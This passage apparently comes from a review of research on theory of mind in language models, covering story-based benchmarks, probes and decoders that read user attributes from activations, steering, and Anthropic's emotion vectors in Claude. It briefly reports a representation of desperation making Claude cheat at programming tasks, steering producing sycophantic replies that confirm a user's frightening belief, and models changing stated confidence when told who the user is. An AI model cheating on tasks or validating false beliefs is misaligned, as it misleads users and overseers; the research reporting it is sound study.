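Saxena and colleagues also tried test-time training, which means briefly retraining the model just before it answers. They add a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the network's layers and train only those. For SimpleToM, they take one behaviour question with its correct answer from the same family of scenarios and adjust the extra weights in three small steps to make the correct option more probable. The model then answers the test question, and they reset the extra weights before the next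 one. For comparison, they put the same question and answer in the prompt instead of training on it.

| Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Test-time training | 99.2 | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Reminder and training | 99.8 | 69.7 | 33.7 |
| Answered example in the prompt | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |

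The best behaviour score, 69.7%, is 40.8 points above the baseline, and the reminder alone accounts for 34.3 of those points. The answered example did almost as well on behaviour but nearly halved the judgment score. Qwen's judgment score also fell with an example, from 74.0% to 45.4%, while GPT-oss's rose from 3.1% to 26.8%.

If the example had made Llama better at reasoning from what Mary knows, its judgments should have improved too. The example was always a behaviour question, so Llama may have learned little from it beyond what a right answer to a behaviour question looks like.

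Neither training nor answered examples were consistently better on the other benchmarks. On OpenToM, examples raised Llama's score from 42.5% to 56.4% and training barely helped it, but examples lowered GPT-oss's score from 35.6% to 28.9%. On Hi-ToM, training raised GPT-oss's score from 32.6% to 47.3%, while examples raised it only to 39.5%.

Chung and colleagues tested which parts of the reminder helped. They gave 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM to Jev, a model that chooses between listed options instead of writing text. Jev scored 65.0% without a reminder, 80.5% with the awareness question but no answer, and 88.5% with the question and its own answer. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from mentioning awareness. With the opposite answer, Jev still scored 75.5%. The rest of the gain came from adding Jev's own answers, but replacing them with a fixed "no" led to the same choice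 on all 200 questions. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that Jev benefited from working out what each particular character knew.

### Missing capacity or unused competence?

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The missing-capacity hypothesis is that a model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a person's mental state to their behaviour. The unused-competence hypothesis is that it has the social knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it when it answers normally. A model with a missing capacity has to learn something new, whereas a better prompt or more consistent use of what it already knows would fix unused competence.

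The reminder is the best evidence that the models have an ability they don't use. It repeats the model's own earlier answer and adds no new fact about Mary. With it, the five large models that Gu and colleagues tested this way got between 83% and 97% of the behaviour questions right, which they could hardly do without some idea of how people who don't know about mould behave. But with the reminder, the model doesn't have to notice for itself that Mary's knowledge matters. Noticing this without help is arguably a large part of applied theory of mind, and may be exactly what the models lack.

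Test-time training and answered examples are weaker evidence, because both give the model correct answers to similar questions and may teach it something new. Saxena and colleagues checked whether the answers mattered by training on the text of the stories alone. Llama stayed at 41.4% on Hi-ToM after this training but reached 54.4% after training on answers. The improvement therefore came from the answers. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show that the knowledge was already in the model.

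The evidence that models lack the capacity comes mainly from DynToM. In one of its stories, Henry, a hotel business analyst, becomes suspicious of guests in the lobby. He learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, then hears about thefts by staff, and finally catches a colleague altering the inventory. An explicit question is what Henry believes in the first scene, and an applied question is how his belief changes over all five scenes. Each question has seven or eight options, so random guessing would get about 14% right. Llama got 15.9% of the applied questions right, and 26.8% when given answered examples.

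To find out whether the models had simply lost track of Henry's beliefs, Saxena and colleagues gave them a correct table of what he believed, felt, intended and did in each scene. Even with the table, Qwen answered just 42.2% of all the questions correctly, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%. These scores suggest that the models lack the capacity to reason about how mental states change, but they understate what Llama can do, since it scored 32.6% overall with answered examples and no table. The failures show only that these remedies don't work well on these models, which have just 7 to 20 billion weights. Saxena and colleagues leave open what much larger models would do.

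John, the panicking student from the opening example, gets the same eight-paragraph reply whether the model is unable to work out that he won't finish it or is able to but doesn't. He is also unlikely to add a reminder that his panic affects how he reads.

### Tests of emotional understanding

Unlike Mary, who doesn't know something, John is frightened. *Heartificial Intelligence* comes closer to his case by evaluating eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier, with four tests that psychologists use on people.

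In the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, test-takers read a short description of a situation and work out what someone is likely to feel. GPT-4o got 80% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, compared with 71% for 118 psychology students in Sydney. TinyLlama, the smallest model, got 24%. All three leading models also had perfect scores on a version of the Strange Stories test, which covers misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion. The paper presents these perfect scores as better than human performance, although the best human group in the comparison was British eight-year-olds.

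The models' results were more uneven with pictures of people's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83% and a group of master's students 67%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Claude and Gemini did poorly, although they had matched or beaten students at reading emotions from text. Claude averaged 40%, and Gemini recognised happiness only 6% of the time.

On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which the paper uses to measure affective empathy, GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology undergraduates scored about 44.5. The questionnaire relies on self-report, so a model's score depends on how its developers trained it to describe itself. Five of the eleven models scored zero, which suggests that they failed or refused to answer.

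Models may also score well on such tests because their training data included the items and answers, which psychologists have published. Gu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in SimpleToM, where three large models judged behaviour somewhat better in stories about misleading containers than in other stories. The container stories resemble the classic Smarties test, in which a child has to say what another person will expect to find in a sweet tube that holds something else.

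Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. Chung and colleagues tested models on 690 multiple-choice questions about emotions, taken from three benchmarks released in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They warn that models may have seen the public benchmarks in training. But a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023, before any of the three was released, averaged 79.7%, so it must have got most of its answers some other way. GPT-5.6 Luna, in 2026, averaged 79.5%. Models could evidently pick out a character's likely emotion from a list by late 2023.

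### Mary is not the user

All these tests are about a third person. *SoMi-ToM* (2025) classifies OpenToM and several other well-known benchmarks as third-person tests, and SimpleToM has the same form. The model reads a story about Mary, a person it never talks to, and the story states the one relevant fact. The question then directs the model to her knowledge or behaviour and lists the possible answers.

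John, by contrast, asks about t-tests, and nothing in his message directs the model to his panic. The model has to notice the panic, decide whether it matters, and write a reply instead of choosing one from a list. That reply may calm John down or make things worse, whereas no answer about Mary can change what she does. A model could therefore do well with Mary and badly with John. The reverse is also possible, because a chat model may have learned from its training conversations to reassure worried users without being able to predict what a worried character will do.

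In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far skill with stories carries over to conversation. They adapted four methods that improve models' scores on story tests, then applied three to both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B and the fourth only to Llama. None reliably helped with maths, coding or editing. In simulated counselling conversations, the best methods raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58.

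They then had 100 people each hold a three-round conversation and rank anonymous replies from the different versions of one model. Agreement between people's rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. Better scores on stories had made no difference that people could consistently notice. A high score with Mary is therefore weak evidence about John, though the result doesn't show that the two skills are unrelated, because the improvements may have been too small to notice.

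## Is there a model of the user inside the network?

Most researchers who have looked for a model of the user inside a network started with facts such as age or gender, which aren't mental states but are easier to label than John's panic. Researchers use much the same methods to look for feelings, and the results can mislead in the same ways.

### Four attributes and a dashboard

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, to predict four attributes of the user: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Few real conversations come with such labels, so they generated between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users of each kind.

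*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists accuracies for two sets of probes. The reading probes, trained on activations taken after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, were 94% to 98% accurate. The control probes, trained on activations taken at the end of the user's own message, were 91% to 96% accurate.

The control probes are a better test of whether the network has a user model, even though they scored slightly lower. A prompt about the user's age may itself cause the network to infer the age, whereas a probe at the end of a message about something else can detect only what the network has computed unprompted.

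The Harvard group also used the control probes for steering. A linear probe has a weight vector **w**, which gives the direction in which the activations **h** have to move for its prediction to change. To steer, the researchers add a multiple of it:

**h**′ = **h** + α**w**

A larger α pushes the activations further towards, say, "upper class". In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended this to several open models. They separately measured how much a user's attributes shift the internal representation and how much editing that representation shifts the reply. Across 120 requests, editing the representation had the same effect on the replies as telling the model the attribute. As they gradually raised the user's apparent socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

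The 2024 study also included a dashboard that showed the probes' current estimates beside the chat and let users change them. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies. Privacy is another reason to want such a display. *Language Models Model Us* points out that users might prefer models not to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or personal beliefs. A dashboard only helps with this if its probes detect what the model has actually assumed.

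### Revealed beliefs

A probe trained on users' true gender learns to predict that gender, which may differ from what the model assumes. If a model mistakes a woman for a man and replies accordingly, a probe that outputs "woman" gives her gender correctly but not the model's assumption about it. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce therefore labelled conversations with what the model assumed about the user.

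They found this out from the model's behaviour. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model that answers in euros has assumed something about where the user lives. Choi and colleagues call this a revealed belief, and they measure it in three steps:

1. They add a follow-up request to the conversation whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence, and have the model answer it several times.
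2. A second language model reads each answer and chooses which value of the attribute it assumes. "None of the above" is always an option, and the researchers repeat the question with the options shuffled.
3. They average the resulting probabilities. The value with the highest average is the revealed belief.

To build a training set, they listed 80 attributes, each with between 3 and 20 values. For each value, language models wrote system prompts (background text that comes before the conversation) that revealed it, and user questions whose answers should depend on it. For example, the system prompt might include the fact that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might then ask how many calories to eat per day.

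The researchers kept a pair only if the revealed belief matched the intended value and the system prompt had made that value more probable. The second condition matters because models have defaults, such as assuming that a user lives in the United States. For Llama-3.1-70B, 109,514 of about 422,000 pairs passed, and for Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of about 399,000. Even when the prompt supplied the attribute, it clearly affected the answers in only about a quarter of cases for the larger model and a fifth for the smaller one. Some of the discarded questions were probably bad, but models don't always use the information about the user that is in their context.

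### A decoder for activations

The researchers then trained a copy of the same language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about activations. They ran the original model on a system prompt and a question, and saved only the activations for the question's words. They inserted these into the decoder in place of the activations for a row of question marks, and asked it, for instance, how often the model thinks the user exercises. Training adjusted the decoder until it gave the right answers.

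The question "How many calories should I be eating per day?" doesn't indicate how much the person exercises, so if the decoder can recover that from the question's activations, self-attention must have carried the information over from the system prompt. This shows that the information had reached a later part of the text, where it could affect the reply. The model needed little inference, since the system prompt almost stated how much the person exercises.

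An ordinary probe handles one attribute, whereas a decoder can take questions about attributes that it never saw in training. Choi and colleagues held back six, including gender and age group, to check this. They judged the decoder by two tests:

- Consistency: how often does the decoder's answer match the model's revealed belief?
- Control: if researchers change the activations until the decoder gives a different answer, and put them back into the original model, do its replies change to match?

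For the control test, researchers might take a user whom the model places in Switzerland and adjust the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder outputs "Lebanon". They then check which country the original model assumes.

A decoder can pass the first test and fail the second. A decoder that received only a middle layer's activations was about as good at reading as one that received all layers. But changing the activations to suit the middle-layer decoder had little effect on the original model, which often replied as if the user hadn't changed. Changing them to suit the all-layer decoder controlled the replies for most pairs of values. The middle-layer decoder's answers must have depended partly on features of the activations that didn't affect the model's replies.

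As an independent check, the researchers traced which neurons led the model to assume a particular country. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one conversation, a user says they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae. When the researchers turned up the France neurons, the model became more likely to give the user's country as France. The decoder's answer also shifted towards France, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies neuron tracing to a user who lifts heavy weights at the gym and whom the model describes as male, which shows that a network's assumption about its user can be just a stereotype.

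A decoder can also miss information that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines similar decoders and distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether the decoder can put it into words. The activations may therefore represent John's panic even if the decoder doesn't mention it.

### Real conversations contain weaker cues

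Choi and colleagues tested the decoders on PRISM, a collection of conversations between chat models and real users who had filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender did.

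These results support the distinction between the truth about a user and the model's assumption, but they are not strong evidence of a rich user model. If about half the users were women, 61% isn't far above guessing. The 73% also covers only gender, and only the smaller model. Other follow-up requests were unusable because they introduced their own bias. When asked to write a story about the user, for example, the Llama models nearly always made the main character female. Only two requests worked, one for a Wikipedia infobox and one for an obituary, and the researchers kept only conversations in which both produced the same gender. They found no usable requests for other attributes or for Llama-3.1-70B.

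Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for using the decoder. With the 70B model, the decoder identified 47% of the PRISM users' genders correctly, compared with 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was asked a multiple-choice question. Scores that far below guessing suggest that the model mostly avoided giving a definite answer. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) similarly reports that when a model's answer revealed no demographic group, the model had usually replied that it had no access to personal data.

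How much a model infers about a user also depends heavily on how the user reveals the information. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked three models for the race of users whose prompts contained cues that they were Black. When the prompt stated the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99.3% of the time, Llama-3.1 99.4% and OLMo-2 65.1%. When the only cue was dialect, GPT-5.2 was correct 9.7% of the time and Llama-3.1 14.5%. When the only cue was the content of earlier conversation, all three were correct less than 2% of the time.

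A probe trained on stated attributes may therefore rely on cues that rarely appear in ordinary conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes on prompts with explicit cues, as *Reading Between the Prompts* did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on other prompts of the same kind and 0.43 on natural conversations. The scores for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B fell in the same way. If this holds for feelings too, a probe trained on messages like "I'm panicking" could easily miss John's panic when he doesn't mention it.

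Holmov and colleagues propose a method that learns from the natural conversations themselves. They ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user after each of about 50,000 training conversations, and record the probability it gives each option. Two copies of the model then take part in the training. The teacher reads the conversation, and a matrix **A** compresses its activations into a user vector **v** of 128 numbers. The student sees only the question about the user. A second matrix, **B**, writes the vector into the student's activations:

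**v** = **A****h**(conversation)

**h**′ = **h**(question) + **B****v**

Training adjusts only **A** and **B**, to bring the student's answers as close as possible to those recorded after the full conversation. Since the student doesn't receive the conversation, its only information about this particular user comes through the 128 numbers. Probes trained on these user vectors scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. These scores measure agreement with what the model would have answered about the user, not whether those answers were correct.

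### How much does the wording give away?

Anyone can guess a user's age group from a mention of grandchildren. The role-played users in the Harvard study wrote messages full of such hints because the researchers had asked for them. Garg wanted to know how much of the probes' accuracy these hints could explain.

He compares every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple information predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. A probe can show that the network has added anything to the simple information only in the range between them, which he calls the headroom.

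Let *T* be the property, *O* the simple information and *I* the full input. When *T* is a quantity, the floor is the share of its variance that the best possible prediction from *O* explains, and the ceiling is the same for *I*:

floor: ρ²<sub>*O*</sub> = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling: ρ²<sub>*I*</sub> = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

If a probe on the activations *H* explains a share *R*²<sub>*H*</sub>, its normalised score is the fraction of the headroom it recovers:

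*U*<sub>*H*</sub> = (*R*²<sub>*H*</sub> − ρ²<sub>*O*</sub>) / (ρ²<sub>*I*</sub> − ρ²<sub>*O*</sub>)

For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. Suppose simple information gives the right answer for 80% of users, the full text for 95%, and a probe for 90%. The probe has then recovered 10 of the 15 percentage points of headroom, or two thirds. If the simple information had already given 90%, the same probe would score zero.

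For the Harvard probes, the simple information was the wording: counts of single words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model involved. This is the text baseline from earlier. The classifier learned from the same role-played conversations as the probes, and the results were as follows (shares of users classified correctly):

| Attribute | Most common class | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
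|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scores below it. The normalised scores aren't much use here, because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08 and a difference of a point or two changes them completely. The reading probe for gender gets 0.27, and the one for education gets −0.24.

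A classifier that saw only the wording of the user's messages predicted traits such as age and class with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's role-play and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes in role-play rather than signs of age or class. A probe trained on the same conversations could pick up the same quirks.

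Not all published probes do this badly. For the Othello network from the opening section, a classifier based on who placed each disc, ignoring later flips, reaches an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe for "black, white or empty" reaches only 0.74, but one for "mine, theirs or empty", relative to the player to move, reaches 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom. So the network represents the board, though not in the terms the first researchers used. Language models may similarly represent their users in terms researchers didn't expect, but conversations written to reveal the answer can't show this.

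The transfer to Reddit is better evidence than the original accuracies. Probes trained on role-play predicted real commenters' gender correctly 89.5% of the time. In Garg's closest comparison, the wording classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, and it was right about gender 76% of the time. But the two results come from different texts, so measuring what the network adds would require running the wording classifier on the same Reddit comments.

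### What the steering results still support

A network may still have a model of the user even if a probe of its activations predicts something about the user no better than the text alone does. Garg acknowledges this, and notes that his method doesn't test whether a network uses the information. A network might represent the user's age and use it constantly, even if anyone could infer the age from the text.

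Steering does test whether a model uses a representation, and it leaves the user's words unchanged, so the objection does not undermine the results of Chen and colleagues. In several open models, steering along certain directions changes the replies in the way that stating the user's attribute does. Together with the control tests at Transluce, this is fairly good evidence that these networks contain something that works like a user model, at least when researchers intervene on it.

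The direction's meaning is harder to determine. If moving along it makes the model recommend more expensive hotels, it might represent the user's wealth, but it might only represent expensive things, in which case the recommendations would change regardless of who was asking. One test would be to have a rich user ask for suggestions for a friend who is short of money. If the direction represents the user's wealth, the model should distinguish it from the friend's, and steering along the direction should have little effect on what the model suggests for the friend.

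Steering can also push the activations further than any real conversation would, so researchers need to compare it with equally large pushes in random directions. Holmov and colleagues did this for 86 attribute changes, such as male to female. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with their user vector changed 78% of the model's answers about the user. Steering along the difference between average activations changed 21%, and steering in a random direction changed 13%. The user vector's advantage was smaller in the other two models. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a random direction changed 27% of the answers, and the user vector changed about twice as many.

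The 78% figure is for answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question about the user that the method learned from. The evidence that steering also changes ordinary replies consists of examples, such as a story whose main character switches gender. Steering one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a person's continent can affect what one would guess about their education. But the result also suggests that the network doesn't fully separate the attributes, or that the method doesn't separate them well.

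All of these experiments used open models, most with 7 to 13 billion weights and the largest with 70 billion. Researchers outside the companies can't steer models such as Claude and GPT, but they can compare the replies that different users get. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models who they were talking to, asked them how they would act, and then asked how confident they were in that answer. When given the name of a well-known Anthropic researcher, 22 of the 24 reported less confidence than when given ordinary people's names, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The effects were mostly small. On Claude Sonnet 5, the average effect for 70 famous people in AI was 1.4 percentage points, and the researcher with the largest effects lowered its confidence by 5.0 points.

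The researchers supplied the names, so this shows that the models use information about the user, but not that they infer it from the user's messages. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 3% of their written reasoning traces. A model's reasoning may therefore give little sign that its answer depends on who is asking.

### From who the user is to what they want

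John's age, gender and education are the same in both messages, but he wants something different from each reply. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same methods to what users are seeking. Sycophancy here means affirming users too readily, such as by telling them they did nothing wrong when they did.

The researchers asked models to rate each user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, including whether the person was seeking emotional support, validation or information. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B as the models processed only the user's message. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probes explained 64% of the variance in the ratings on average, and 91% for emotional support.

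The 91% figure warrants the same caution as the results of the age probes. People who want emotional support tend to write about feelings and relationships, so a classifier that counted words on those subjects might also do well. Probes trained only on requests for personal advice still worked on the other kinds of text, including trivia questions and questions about cancer, but not quite as well. This makes it less likely that the probes had merely learned to tell one collection of texts from another.

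Steering again gives better evidence. When Cheng and colleagues pushed the activations towards "seeking emotional support" or "seeking validation", the replies became more validating, and when they pushed towards "seeking information", the replies became less validating. Unexpectedly, pushing towards "seeking objectivity" made the replies vaguer. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophantic replies reduced sycophancy about as much as steering what the model assumed about the user, but it lowered the replies' scores from a reward model by over 50% in the worst case, compared with about 10%. Cheng and colleagues warn that the steering directions may still capture correlated features of language, or that some other internal variable may cause the changes in the replies.

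A model can also act on a wrong assumption about what the user wants. The researchers wrote questions that implicitly sought validation and asked people what kind of support the asker wanted. When the question was addressed to another person, 94% of the answers were reassurance or comfort. When people imagined asking an AI the same question, only 58% were, and the rest were objective information. The models still rated these users high on seeking validation, averaging above 0.72.

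## Does the model represent what the user feels, and does that reach the reply?

Only the developer of a commercial model such as Claude can examine its activations. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when the research began, represents emotions. Much of the study concerns Claude's own conduct, including the finding that a representation of desperation makes it cheat at programming tasks. But several experiments concern what Claude represents about the user.

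### 171 emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics. In every story a character felt the emotion, but Claude had to convey it through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations, without using the word itself or a direct synonym. A nervous character keeps wiping his palms on his jeans, for example.

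They then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its activations about two thirds of the way through the network. The vector for an emotion *e* is a difference between averages:

**v**<sub>*e*</sub> = average activations for stories about *e* − average activations across all the emotions

The averages start at the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionless dialogues, since that variation must reflect something other than emotion. They measured how active an emotion vector is at a token by how far the activations there point in its direction.

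Other models have similar vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeats the method on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, as in Claude, the main axis runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. Anthropic doesn't find this arrangement surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might produce it too. A vector for fear doesn't identify who is afraid.

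### A dose of Tylenol

To test whether vectors made from stories respond to more than emotional wording, Anthropic varied how many milligrams of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, a user said they had taken for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Only the number in the message changed, so Claude must have inferred the danger from it.

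However, the "terrified" vector can become more active when the situation is dangerous but the user isn't terrified. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and would like some more Tylenol. The vector was more active when this user had taken 8,000 mg than when they had taken 1,000 mg, even on the user's own words. Anthropic interprets this activity as an assessment of the situation, which is useful for writing a reply but doesn't amount to understanding what the user feels.

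In a closer example, a user says that things with their partner have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The rest of the message, about throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow, is the same in both versions. The activations on these shared words hardly differed in the early layers, but the difference in mood persisted in the late layers. Just before the reply, the "happy" vector was much more active in the "really good" version. Claude may likewise process John's question about t-tests differently after an anxious opening than after a confident one, even though the question is the same in both messages.

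### The user's mood and the tone of the reply

A "happy" vector active just before a reply could reflect the user's happiness or the cheerful tone Claude is about to adopt. To separate the two, Anthropic wrote eight messages whose mood should differ from that of a sensible reply. In one, the user has put their entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a colleague recommended. In another, they have had sharp chest pains for weeks but are sure it's nothing. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message, and again at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

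The measurements in the user's message and at the colon barely correlated (*r* = 0.11). Those at the colon predicted the emotion in the first 20 tokens of the reply better (*r* = 0.87) than those in the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). So Claude's activations reflect the tone of its reply before it starts writing, and that tone isn't simply carried over from the user's mood.

Eight messages are a very small sample. Anthropic also chose them because the moods should differ, so the first correlation is probably higher than 0.11 in ordinary conversations. Activations at the colon have a built-in advantage as a predictor because the network computes the reply's first token from them. The correlations also don't show that the user's mood influenced the reply's tone, since Claude's concern about the chest pains may be a response to the symptom alone.

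One vector, "loving", became more active between the user's message and the colon in all eight cases, whether the user had lost their job after fifteen years or had just learned that honey never spoils. Anthropic suggests that Claude prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses. The result is consistent with care, since a caring person can be kind to people in any mood, but it is equally consistent with a fixed habit, like the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in empathic replies.

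Claude was blunt about the chest pains and playful about the honey, so the "loving" vector can't be the only thing that shapes its replies. The vector would be evidence of adaptation if it rose more for people who need more warmth. If it rose equally for the panicking John and the confident John, it would reflect Claude's manner rather than John's state. We can't tell which is true from Anthropic's eight messages, because they differ in subject as well as mood.

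Some of Claude's emotional tone seems to be a general manner that doesn't depend on the prompt. Anthropic compared the finished model with the pretrained one on neutral and emotionally charged prompts. Further training had changed the vectors' activity in much the same way on both (a correlation of 0.90), though somewhat more strongly on the charged prompts. Claude had become more reflective and gloomy and less exuberant on both kinds of prompt.

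More warmth isn't always better for the user, either. When the researchers steered Claude towards "loving", its replies became more sycophantic. In one test message, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely puts the apparent predictions down to coincidence and selective memory, and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety. With steering, Claude replies more warmly but confirms the frightening belief, calling the paintings a "profound gift" and recommending more hopeful subjects.

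### "I" and "you"

Since the story vectors don't identify whose emotion they represent, Anthropic looked for some that do. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, and computed vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The resulting vectors fell into two groups:

| | During the user's turn | During the assistant's turn |
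|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Vectors within a group pointed in similar directions. For example, the vector for the user's anger during the user's turn was similar to the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. Vectors from different groups were nearly at right angles, so the activations can change a lot along one while barely changing along the other. The original story vectors were more similar to those in the present-speaker group.

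Claude represents the user's emotions separately from those it expresses, but Anthropic found no emotion vectors reserved for the user. The vectors were much the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They work like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking. While Claude is writing its reply, the other speaker is the user, so an active "other speaker is afraid" vector is information about the user even though the vector isn't specific to users.

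Steering provides the best evidence that this information affects replies. Anthropic gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude.", which contains no cue to the user's mood, and pushed Claude's activations along one other-speaker vector at a time. With "afraid", Claude told the user that they were safe. With "nervous", it told them not to worry and asked what they needed, and with "angry", it apologised. The present-speaker vectors instead made Claude express the emotion as its own. With "afraid", it wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help.

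Most of these replies would suit such a user, so this is causal evidence that the representation affects the reply. But the evidence comes from only one short greeting and a dozen emotions, and some of the results make no sense. For example, with "surprised", Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

It is also unclear what the other-speaker vectors represent. Researchers measure the similarity of two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The present-speaker vectors closest to "other speaker is angry" were "sorry" (0.36) and "guilty" (0.34), so the vector may represent the user's anger, an apologetic reaction to it, or both. "Other speaker is nervous" was closest to "impatient" and "grumpy", even though steering with it produced reassurance. One test would be to steer with the "other speaker is angry" vector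 and ask Claude how the user feels. If the vector represents only a reaction, Claude should become more apologetic but no more likely to say that the user is angry.

### Remembering without a standing record

Anthropic found no persistent representation of the user's emotional state, or any other speaker's, in Claude's activations. The emotion vectors are active where an emotion is relevant to the upcoming text and can be inactive elsewhere.

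The researchers looked for a lasting representation of emotion by training a probe on dialogues that began with a description of how a character felt. The character then showed the feeling, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. The probe picked the right one of 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

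The search did find vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't show. The anger vector is active when someone who has good reason to be angry says they aren't. Vectors like these could help a model detect panic that a user hides behind short, calm sentences, but only if something else in the conversation indicates it.

Even without a lasting record, Claude could recover what a user felt earlier, because of how attention works. For each token, the network computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A later token produces a query **q**, and the network compares this with the key **k**<sub>*i*</sub> of every token *i* up to that point to give each one a weight:

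*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(**q** · **k**<sub>*i*</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(**q** · **k**<sub>*j*</sub> / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key, and the weights add up to 1. The later token receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>**v**<sub>*i*</sub>. If its query closely matches the key for "panicking", most of the sum can come from that word, even if the word is several pages back.

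In another experiment, Claude seems to keep track of which person feels which emotion. The researchers wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, Claude's representation of that person's emotion was barely active in the early layers but became active in the later ones, while activity for the other person's emotion stayed low.

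Suppose John writes that he is panicking and then spends three messages sorting out a spreadsheet. The model doesn't have to keep representing his panic during those messages, because the keys and values from his first message are still available. But if none of its queries match those keys when he asks about t-tests, he will get the same reply as anyone else.

### From the message into the reply

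Bollepally and colleagues traced emotions from the user's message into the reply in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes on people's descriptions of situations in ten emotional categories, with 400 descriptions per category. The best probe, at layer 11 of 28, identified the category of new descriptions 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a baseline that uses weighted word counts. A probe on the input to the first layer got 54.5%, no better than the word counts, so the nine-point gain came from the network's processing of the words.

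Nine points is a modest gain over a baseline that ignores word order, partly because some of the categories are near-synonyms. Both methods could tell "afraid" from "terrified" only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probe did much better with more distinct emotions, telling "furious" from "grateful" 98.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for word counts.

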